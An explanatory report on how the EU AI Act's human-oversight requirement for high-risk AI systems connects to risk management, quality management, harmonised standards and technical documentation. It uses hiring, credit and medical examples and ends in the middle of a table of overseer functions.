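# Human oversight as a risk control under the EU AI Act: risk management, quality management, technical documentation and evidence

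## What does the AI Act require, of whom and from when?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of uses, imposes transparency duties on others, and sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to diagnose disease. One of these requirements, in Article 14, is that developers design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers must build in this oversight and be able to prove that they did, using the risk management system, quality management system and technical documentation that the Act also requires.

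The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

### Regulating AI as a product

The Act works much like EU law on toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set the required result, and the manufacturer decides how to achieve it. Before selling the product, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the product achieves that result. Some assessments also involve an independent organisation called a notified body. After the product is on sale, market surveillance authorities can inspect it, demand its documentation, and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it. Article 14 likewise lists what a person overseeing the system must be able to do, and the developer works out which screens, alarms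 and procedures make that possible.

The Act fits imperfectly with product safety law because it also protects fundamental rights. An engineer can test a lift by loading it until the cable fails, but nobody has a comparable test for how much discrimination in a shortlist of job candidates is too much. The draft European standard on risk management, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces in part, starts from "product-safety-focused risk management" and applies the same process to rights as to health and safety. But it specifies no acceptable levels of risk and leaves each developer to set its own criteria.

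### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

Duties under the Act depend on role. Under Article 3, the provider is the person or body that creates an AI system, or commissions one, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even if it charges nothing. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* page prints both definitions alongside the oversight rules. A deployer can become a provider, for example by substantially modifying a high-risk system, and then takes on the provider's duties.

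Besides the provider and the deployer, human oversight involves an overseer, the natural person assigned to oversee the system in use. The overseer normally works for the deployer, so the provider has to design the system for someone it does not employ and may never meet.

A system can be high-risk by either of two routes. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, among them recruitment and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists existing EU product laws; an AI system that is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. Three cases show how this works out:

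- In hiring, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applications. The company is the provider, the employer that buys the tool is the deployer, and the recruiter who reviews the rankings is the overseer. The tool is high-risk under Annex III.
- In credit, a bank builds a model to score loan applicants and uses it in its own branches. Putting a system into service for one's own use counts, so the bank is provider and deployer at once. This is also an Annex III use.
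- In medicine, a manufacturer sells software that flags suspected tumours on scans. The manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and a radiologist oversees. The software is high-risk through Annex I if medical device law requires a notified body to assess it.

Article 6(3) exempts systems listed in Annex III from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Commission has released draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They also cover the role of human oversight in classification, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

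### The articles and how they connect

Seven articles carry most of the weight for oversight.

- Article 9 requires a risk management system. The provider identifies and evaluates the risks of the system in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, adopts measures against them, and repeats the exercise throughout the system's life, until the risk that remains is acceptable.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation, a file that the provider draws up before sale and keeps up to date.
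- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events (logs) over its lifetime.
- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions for use, and these have to describe the oversight measures.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, through measures the provider builds into the system, measures the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both.
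- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects.
- Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions by which the provider's organisation ensures that its systems comply.

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things: understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output; interpret the output correctly; decide not to use the output or to override it; and intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. The oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy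 and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless the system is used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and the rule is disproportionate under the applicable law.

The links between the articles let an authority trace oversight on paper. Articles 8 to 15, which form Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, concern the product. Article 17, in Section 3, concerns the organisation behind it. Article 17(1)(g) makes the Article 9 risk management system part of the quality management system, so a provider cannot run risk management as a one-off exercise by the development team. Article 11 requires the provider to show in the technical documentation that the system meets all the Section 2 requirements, including oversight.

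Under Article 9, the provider of the hiring tool might identify a risk that recruiters reject low-ranked candidates without opening their applications. It might respond with an oversight measure under Article 14, such as a screen that displays the application before the recruiter can reject the candidate. The instructions for use then have to explain that screen, the logs can show whether recruiters override the ranking, and the quality management system determines who in the company approves the design and who reviews it later. All of this produces documents, and an authority would look in the technical file for the case that the measure meets Article 14.

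### Harmonised standards

Requirements as general as "effectively overseen" leave a provider unsure how much oversight is enough. EU product law addresses this through harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation, to cover ten areas, including human oversight. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, which is normally followed by a formal vote. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

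Citation gives a standard its legal effect. A system that complies with a cited standard is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the articles of the Act. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use one must show compliance by other means, and Article 17 requires its quality management system to set these out. An international certificate does not remove the need to show compliance with the Act. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI management standard, out of line with the quality management system the Act requires.

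The standards work missed its first deadline of April 2025 and its second of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the standards bodies adopted in October 2025. A small drafting group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its enquiry could skip the formal vote.

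Several bodies publish the dates of each step. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) follows the committee's work. DIN, the German standards institute, lists its national consultations in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *AI Risk Management* (2026). Catalogue entries such as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* record enquiries and votes, and the tracker Digital Policy Alert covers adoption and citation. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

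| Standard | Subject | Steps so far | Cited in the Official Journal? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management (Article 17) | Enquiry closed end of January 2026, without approval; formal vote closed 11 June 2026; adopted 12 July 2026 | Yes, 14 October 2026 | ETUC; iTeh Standards; Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (Article 9) | Submitted to enquiry 7 May 2026; German consultation 11 September to 11 November 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 | No, still a draft | iTeh Standards; DIN |
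| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (Article 14) | German draft published 7 August 2026; German consultation until 7 October 2026 | No, still a draft | DIN |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (Article 12) | Submitted to enquiry 28 May 2026 | No, still a draft | iTeh Standards |

EN 18286 fell short in the enquiry, both on the number of national members in favour and on the vote weighted by population. The enquiry drew 1,288 comments, which the committee worked through before the formal vote. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 then made it the first standard cited under the Act. It is not entirely clear which articles the resulting presumption of conformity covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a route to conformity with Article 17 in particular, but the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes the presumption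 as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. A provider relying on EN 18286 should check the scope of the presumption in the standard's annex and the citing decision. EN 18286 applies to the organisation, and no cited standard yet sets out how to design oversight into a particular product.

The draft requirements on human oversight have moved from one part of prEN 18229 to another. In February 2026, oversight was still one of three subjects in prEN 18229-1, "Logging, transparency and human oversight". *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, shows that by March the institute had registered a separate Part 3 covering transparency and oversight. By July, Part 3 covered only oversight, according to the list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The May 2026 draft on risk management refers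 readers to Part 1, under its old title, for oversight requirements, but Part 1 now covers only logging, so anyone using the two drafts has to correct the reference themselves.

The Parliament's timeline of 21 October listed every standard except EN 18286 as still under development. A provider should look up the results of the enquiry votes on the risk management and oversight drafts before relying on either. If a draft passes and skips the formal vote, the committee will address the comments only in the next version, so the first published standard may look much like the enquiry text. If a draft fails, it would probably need about another half-year of work, judging by EN 18286. Even on the planned date of 30 March 2027, the risk management standard would appear only eight months before the first high-risk rules apply, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it, which took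 about three months for EN 18286.

Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. Ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the oversight draft. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

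The missing standards are one reason the deadlines moved. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, cites their delay in its second recital and entered into force on 27 July 2026. For Annex III systems such as the hiring tool and the credit model, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than under the original Act. For systems in Annex I products, such as the tumour-detection software, they apply from 2 August 2028, one year later than before. These dates are fixed, so a provider has to comply on time even if its standard arrives late.

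The amendment changed when the oversight requirements apply, but not what they require. The Commission's consolidated text marks amended passages, and Article 14 has none. The 2024 Act already allowed small and medium-sized enterprises to supply the technical documentation in simplified form. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus simplifies documentation duties for these enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. They must all still comply with Article 14, so a twenty-person company selling a hiring tool in December 2027 will have to show that a recruiter can oversee it.

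## In what sense is human oversight a risk control?

Under Article 14(2), the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks, both when people use a system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The European Commission's consolidated text emphasises risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", such as those on data quality, transparency and accuracy. This makes oversight a risk control, meaning a measure that reduces a risk to a specified level or keeps it there. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German association for electrical engineering, treats oversight as a control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system.

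A provider that adds a stop button therefore has to know which risk the button reduces, and roughly by how much. Article 14(1) requires every high-risk system to allow effective oversight, so a provider can't leave oversight out even if its other controls already work well. Article 14(2) introduces the persisting risks with the words "in particular", which makes them the main target of oversight but not a precondition for it. If the remaining risk is low, the provider can use lighter measures, but it still needs some.

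### From a hazard to a residual risk

The provider uses the repeated process in Article 9 to work out what oversight has to achieve. The European Commission's *Article 9* page shows the article as amended to July 2026.

The provider begins by identifying and analysing the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the system in its intended use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), terms of service that exclude a high-risk use are not enough to remove it from the intended use if the provider's marketing promotes it. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm, as the annex headings in the sample from iTeh Standards show. In the hiring tool, the hazard might be a model that has learned to mark applicants down for career gaps. In the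 risk scenario, it ranks a parent returning to work near the bottom of the list. The situation becomes hazardous when a recruiter starts rejecting people from the bottom up, and the harm is that a suitable applicant loses a fair chance at the job. Oversight acts late in this chain. The model stays biased, and the recruiter tries to keep that bias from harming the applicant.

The provider then estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. At this step, Article 9(2)(b) also requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft standard counts both intentional and unintentional misuse by all relevant types of user, which would include a recruiter who ignores the instructions and rejects the bottom half of the list without reading it.

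To evaluate the risk, the provider compares the estimate with its risk acceptability criteria. The draft standard requires these criteria to be objective. Separate clauses cover setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and part of an annex covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The draft leaves the actual limits to the provider, so a provider that sets them after estimating the risk can always choose limits that the risk falls within.

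Article 9(2)(c) adds risks identified through post-market monitoring, and Article 9(2)(d) requires "appropriate and targeted" measures. The drafting leaves a gap because point (d) refers only to the risks identified under point (a), which covers intended use, while misuse first appears in point (b). Read alone, point (d) would let a provider evaluate the risks of misuse and then do nothing about them. But Article 9(5) refers to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2" as a whole, and Article 14(2) expressly mentions misuse, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the gap.

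After adopting its measures, the provider judges the residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The overall judgement is important for oversight because measures that work separately may not work together. Suppose a provider identifies five hazards in the hiring tool and answers each with a warning to the recruiter. Each warning might work well alone, but a recruiter with two hundred applications to read has to divide their attention among all five. The overall residual risk may then be unacceptable even though the risk from each hazard was judged acceptable. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the provider must then find further measures or keep the product off the market.

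### The order of controls

Article 9(5) lists three kinds of measure. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must mitigate and control the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The list of measures in Article 9 seems to set at least a partial order of priority, although VDE says that the Article sets none and that the standard supplies one. Mitigation under point (b) addresses "risks that cannot be eliminated", so a provider can't know what belongs there until it has tried to design the risk out. The Article does not explicitly put information and training last, and the standards are clearer on that step.

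EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, sets an explicit order of priority. The manufacturer first looks for an inherently safe design, then for protective measures, and only then for safety information and training. Clause 9.1 of the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228 is headed "Hierarchy of risk control", and VDE describes the same three stages in its account of the standard. Human oversight can appear at any of these stages.

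| Stage | Article 9(5) | EN ISO 14971 | prEN 18228, as VDE describes it | Example of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate or reduce risks by design, as far as technically feasible | Inherently safe design and manufacture | Inherently safe design | The hiring tool cannot send a rejection until a recruiter confirms it |
| 2 | Mitigate and control risks that cannot be eliminated | Protective measures in the device or its manufacture | Protective measures | The credit model alerts bank staff to a sudden rise in refusals, and a stop function sends applications to manual review |
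| 3 | Inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them | Safety information and, where appropriate, training | User information and training | The manufacturer trains radiologists on the kinds of tumour its software tends to miss |

In the stage 1 example, the tool cannot act without confirmation, which eliminates by design the risk that the software rejects somebody with no human involved. A recruiter could still confirm a bad rejection, because protection against bad rankings depends on a person's judgement. A provider that classifies the whole arrangement as "safe design" is therefore claiming a protection that the software does not provide.

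The measures also reduce risk in different ways. Confirmation lowers the probability of harm, because somebody can catch an error before it takes effect. A stop function mostly limits how far the harm spreads, since some applicants will have received a wrong refusal before anybody uses it. Training doesn't reduce risk by itself, but it can make the other two measures work better.

Clause 9 of prEN 18228 also resembles the medical standard in the steps after the ranking. Both require the provider to implement and verify its controls, evaluate the residual risk, and check that risk control is complete. But EN ISO 14971 has two further steps that have no heading of their own in clause 9. One is a check for new risks that the controls themselves create. Oversight can create such risks. For example, a recruiter who can override a ranking of applicants might reject a well-ranked applicant out of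 prejudice. A provider should run this check on its oversight measures, whatever the final standard requires.

The other step is a benefit-risk analysis. If a risk still fails the criteria and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, EN ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, point out that the Commission's original proposal for the Act copied much of its wording on risk from medical device law but left out the reference to the benefit-risk ratio. The final Article 9(5) does not mention it either. Legal scholars disagree about whether a provider may still weigh benefits when deciding if a risk is acceptable. If it may not, a provider whose hiring tool fails its criteria cannot justify the risk by its benefits, as a manufacturer of surgical equipment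 can, and will be more tempted to claim that human oversight reduces the risk enough to meet them.

### Which risks are in scope, and how the requirements interact

Article 9(3) limits the provider's responsibility under Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by supplying adequate technical information. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace this wording to amendments by the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

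Oversight measures can take the form of design, such as a confirmation screen, or technical information, such as a warning about the model's weak spots. If an employer knows the tool's limits and deliberately uses it to screen out older applicants, the provider may have no reasonable way to address that risk. Understaffing is harder to classify. The provider cannot hire more recruiters for its customer, but it can state how long a proper review takes or design the tool to flag reviews that last three seconds. If such a step is reasonable, the risk is within scope. Article 9(3) therefore gives providers less reason to ignore the overseer's working conditions than it may first appear.

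Article 9(3) also fits awkwardly with Articles 9(5) and 14(2). Article 9(5) lists training as a measure, but Article 9(3) mentions only design and technical information, so a risk that only training could reduce is arguably out of scope. Article 14(2) contains no such limit, so a provider that excludes a risk from its Article 9 analysis would still have to explain why its oversight measures need not address it.

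Article 9(4) requires the provider, when choosing its measures, to consider the combined effects of all the requirements in the section, so as to minimise risks more effectively while striking an appropriate balance between them. Some requirements reinforce each other. Better training data leaves fewer bad rankings for the recruiter to catch, and logs let the provider see whether the recruiter catches them. Requirements may also conflict. A confidence score beside each applicant's name helps the recruiter interpret the ranking, as Article 14 requires, but it might also lead the recruiter to stop reading any application with a score above 90. A provider that signs off each article separately, perhaps with a different team for each, will miss these interactions.

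### May oversight bring an unacceptable risk within the criteria?

Suppose the career-gap problem in the hiring tool remains above the provider's limit after a good deal of work on the model. The Act does not directly specify whether the provider may then add a human reviewer, recalculate the risk, and declare it acceptable.

The wording of the Act fairly strongly supports treating human oversight as a risk control. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks, especially those that remain after the other requirements have been applied. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its controls. It would be odd for the Act to require a control in order to reduce a risk and then forbid the provider from counting that reduction when assessing residual risk.

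Safety practice supports this view. Manufacturers of medical devices rely on alarms and trained users for risks that they cannot design out, and EN ISO 14971 requires them to evaluate the residual risk with those measures in place. Assessing the tumour-detection software without the radiologist would not reflect how it is intended to be used. A rate of missed tumours that would be intolerable if the software worked alone might be acceptable if it gives a second opinion to a doctor who also reads the scan.

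AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of an insulin pump. A physical fault corrupts the blood readings, the system proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. Improving the model would not repair the sensor, so a doctor's check addresses a risk that would remain. The example also shows why the order of controls matters, because a pump that tests its own sensor would often catch the fault before a doctor had to. The guide adds that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be. It does not say that a provider with more oversight can use weaker checks.

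The argument against treating human oversight as a risk control starts with the ways people can fail at it. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, told Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Walter warned that overseers may rely on a recommendation when they should use their own judgement, or distrust a system that is right, and that even experienced professionals such as judges may lack the skill of evaluating an algorithm's advice. Experiments on how often this happens are relevant to how a provider can show that its oversight works, but the legal argument rests only on a person's performance being less predictable than a software lock's and the provider having little control over it after the sale.

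Incentives make this worse, because fixing a biased model costs the provider money, whereas the deployer pays most of the cost of a human reviewer. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in whatever way lowers their costs. The provider sets the limit on acceptable risk and estimates how many errors the overseer will catch. With some freedom over both numbers, it can make almost any risk look acceptable.

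The rules on classification leave open how much human oversight should count as a risk control. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person in the loop does not change whether a system counts as high-risk. One could ask why oversight should make a specific risk acceptable if it doesn't make a hiring tool less than high-risk. But classification determines only which systems must go through risk management, and oversight may still count as a control within that process.

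A provider that counts on oversight to reduce a risk commits itself to overseers catching a minimum share of errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hiring tool ranks 4 in every 100 suitable applicants so low that the employer would reject them, and that the provider's limit is 1 in 100. If recruiters catch a share *d* of these errors, the remaining rate is 4 × (1 − *d*) per 100, so they have to catch at least 75%. If the provider first improves the model and cuts the errors to 1.6 in 100, recruiters only need to catch 37.5%. The calculation is optimistic, since it assumes that recruiters never reject a suitable applicant whom the tool ranked correctly. Still, it turns "a human reviews the output" into a testable claim and shows how much larger a share of errors overseers must catch when the design is poor.

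### How far design has to go first

Much of the dispute is about when the provider may stop improving the design and start relying on people. Article 9(5)(a) requires design measures as far as technically feasible, and it does not exempt a provider that could reach its limit for acceptable risk more cheaply with a reviewer. If retraining the model on better data is feasible, the provider has to do it, even if a recruiter could catch the same errors. The strongest objection to counting oversight as a risk control is that it excuses poor design. The requirement answers this objection, but only if "technically feasible" is a demanding test.

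How far providers must reduce risk remains unsettled, and the main question is whether they may take cost into account. The Commission's 2021 proposal required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2023, Fraser and Bello y Villarino discussed that proposal and its amendments and called this standard unworkable, citing the history of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to EN ISO 14971 because it allowed economic considerations into judgements about risk. Notified bodies then complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard explicitly based on reasonableness that still favours caution, such as "as low as reasonably practicable", which excuses a company only from measures whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the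 risk.

The final Act softened "as far as possible" to "as far as technically feasible", but it did not adopt Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, nevertheless reads the result as a version of "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, a provider could choose a human reviewer over a redesign if the redesign's cost were grossly out of proportion to its benefit, but not merely because the reviewer is cheaper. On a literal reading of "technically feasible", cost would not matter.

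The literal reading is closer to the text, but it gives the provider no obvious point at which to stop, since there is nearly always something else to try. A more workable test is what comparable providers already do. Under the draft standard, the provider has to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, defined as accepted good practice and not the latest experimental research. If competing hiring tools have largely removed the penalty for career gaps, a provider that leaves it in and cites the recruiter's oversight will struggle to argue that nothing more was feasible.

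The better view, then, is that a provider may count oversight towards acceptability, but only for the risk that remains after feasible design measures, and only to the extent that it can show that oversight reduces that risk. Article 9 also supports the second condition. Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, so it cannot assume an ideal overseer, and Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The limits may be tighter still where the deployer has to carry out the measure. The contents list that DIN publishes for the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, includes a clause on "Limitations on residual risk" for these measures.

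No authority has confirmed this view. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification and leave the requirements to later guidelines. Those will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under Recital 65 of the Act, providers should already document and explain their choice of measures and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. In the meantime, a cautious provider could also estimate each risk with and without the overseer and record both figures. If the hiring tool's risk is 1.6 in 100 without the recruiter and 0.9 in 100 with the recruiter, a reader of the file can see how much of the safety case depends on the recruiter and can ask for evidence that recruiters catch that many errors.

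## How does a provider get from a risk to an oversight measure?

To design an oversight measure, a provider first describes how a harm would come about, then works out how long a person would have to prevent it, and only then chooses a screen, an alarm or a review. Clause 5.2 of the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, follows the same order. Its headings, in the contents list that DIN publishes, include, in this order, "Identification of risk scenarios", "Reaction timeframe" and "Selection and documentation of measures". The list gives only headings, so for now most of the detail has to come from the Act, official guidance and research.

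The finished standard is unlikely to tell a provider which measure to use. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), says it may not be possible to prescribe oversight measures for every AI system in advance. The JRC expects the standard to regulate how providers select, implement and test them. An international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the same subject, but the JRC notes that a document containing only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity.

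### Describing the risk scenario

A useful risk scenario describes what goes wrong, where an overseer could notice it, and what happens if nobody does. A statement like "the model may be biased" is too vague to design an oversight measure around.

In an invented example, a large employer uses a more autonomous version of the hiring tool to screen the CVs of 10,000 applicants a month. The system sorts them into a shortlist and a reject pile, and emails the rejections itself unless a recruiter steps in. It wrongly rejects 3% of all applicants, or 300 people a month.

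Those 300 errors can arise at different points. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) splits such a system into five stages. Software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and draws up a shortlist, and a person makes the final decision. If the software misreads the dates in a two-column CV, so that an experienced applicant appears never to have worked, a recruiter can catch the error if the screen shows the extracted dates beside the original CV. But if the software reads the CV correctly and the model then penalises a career gap, the same screen shows nothing wrong. The provider should treat these as two scenarios, because they probably need different measures. Punzi and colleagues also warn that a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may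 not get the technical information it needs. Without it, the provider may be unable to explain a low score to the recruiter.

Other errors can't be seen in any single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager gets a warning about audio quality and transcription errors for each applicant. A technician tracks scores across groups of applicants over time, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported pattern is a fairness problem. The team found, when documenting this case, that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. A scenario should therefore name who is responsible for noticing each sign of trouble.

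### How long does a person have to react?

The reaction time runs from when an overseer could first notice the problem to when the harm occurs or becomes hard to undo. In that time, the overseer has to notice and understand the problem, decide what to do and act, and the system has to respond.

The time available for oversight varies widely between uses. In air traffic control, another case that Gaube and colleagues document, AI tools predict traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, but a controller cannot pause an aircraft to think. If the CV system emails a rejection within seconds, a recruiter has no time to prevent it. Someone who spots the mistake a week later can reopen the application, but the employer may have filled the job by then.

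Providers can often design a system to give people time to intervene. If the CV system holds every rejection for five working days, recruiters have that long to stop a wrong one, and the delay does the employer little harm.

But those five days only help if recruiters reach the cases before the time runs out. With 20 working days in a month, 500 applications arrive each day. Checking a random half of them, 250 cases, at three minutes each takes 12.5 hours. One recruiter working eight hours can check 160, so the backlog grows by 90 cases a day. After about nine working days, new cases have to wait more than five days, and the system sends out rejections before a recruiter has checked them.

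The provider should therefore calculate reaction time for a busy month with realistic staffing. Clause 5.2 of the draft standard has a heading for "Overload and conflict". In TechDispatch (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time. If no person could react in the time available, the provider needs a different kind of control.

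### Choosing between three kinds of measure

The draft standard divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The descriptions below follow the ordinary meaning of those terms.

In retrospective review, an overseer checks all of a system's outputs, or a sample, after the system has produced them. Nobody has to watch the system as it runs, and the overseer can compare many cases at once, but harm may already have happened by the time of the review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight interfaces, predicts that retrospective review will become more common because it scales better as systems grow more autonomous.

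With alert-triggered intervention, the overseer steps in when something crosses a limit. The CV system might flag applications whose dates it could not read, or whose scores fall just below the cut-off. Recruiters then spend their time where errors are likely, but they depend on the alerts, and the system raises none when the model confidently marks down an applicant for a career gap. If the provider lowers the limit to catch more errors, recruiters get more false alarms and may start to dismiss them.

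Under continuous monitoring, the overseer watches the system as it runs and can intervene at any moment. This suits processes where conditions change quickly and a late correction is useless, such as air traffic control. It is also the most demanding option for people, who struggle to stay alert when watching passively for long periods, as Gaube and colleagues point out. For CV screening, it would mostly waste recruiters' time, except perhaps in the first days after a model update, when a sudden jump in rejections could indicate a fault.

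A provider will often need more than one measure. In the CV system, alerts suit the misread dates, since software can often detect that it has failed to read something. The career-gap penalty calls for retrospective review, in which someone compares the outcomes of applicants with and without gaps.

### Does a person have to approve every decision?

People who debate oversight often use the terms "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, as when every rejection needs a recruiter's approval. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent or change the result, as when rejections go out after five days unless a recruiter objects.

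Spain's AI agency, AESIA, says that a person usually needs to validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It defines human-on-the-loop more narrowly than Baum and Laux, as review after a fully automated action, and calls this "not particularly recommended" for high-risk systems because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. The draft standard, by contrast, recognises retrospective review as one of its three categories.

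Part of this disagreement is about timing. AESIA's objection concerns actions that have already taken effect. Baum and Laux treat review before an output takes effect as a form of real-time oversight, however long the review takes, because the reviewer can still change the outcome. Checking rejections during the five-day hold therefore addresses AESIA's concern about irreversible harm, but it doesn't follow AESIA's advice to validate every action. The draft's heading doesn't specify whether "retrospective" means after the output or after its effects, so a provider should check the clause before relying on it.

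The text of the Act gives more support to the draft standard. Article 14(4)(d) lists the ability to "reverse" an output, which would make little sense if people had to approve every output first. Article 14(5) requires prior confirmation by people only for remote biometric identification, a rule that would be largely redundant if every high-risk system needed approval in advance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. A provider may still find that only prior approval is proportionate to its risk, as AESIA does for insulin doses. A provider that sells in Spain and chooses another measure would be wise to record why.

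Data protection law may require a gate anyway. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people, and many lawyers read it as requiring a person in the decision process. An employer that lets the CV system reject half its applicants without human review could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22.

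A gate guarantees that somebody acts, but it can't ensure that they think about the decision. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 500 times a day without judging any application is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not count this as oversight. They also see a conflict when the person who runs a process must oversee it too, and suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at the overall pattern of decisions.

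### What the overseer must be able to see and do

After choosing a kind of measure, the provider turns the abilities in Article 14(4) into product functions. The draft standard has separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving the system to a safe state, so a provider should not assume that one "reject recommendation" button covers them all.

| Function | Article 14(4) | In the CV-screening system | What the provider could easily miss |
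|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | (a) | The recruiter sees rejection rates for each job and alerts about unreadable CVs | The recruiter needs to know what a normal rate looks like |
| Stay aware of automation bias | (b) | The screen shows the CV first and the score only after the recruiter has noted a view | A general warning at login is easy to ignore |
| Interpret | (c) | The extracted information appears beside the original CV, with the main reasons for the score | The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the score |
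| Disregard | (d) | The recruiter sets the score aside and assesses the application afresh | The old score may still affect a later ranking |
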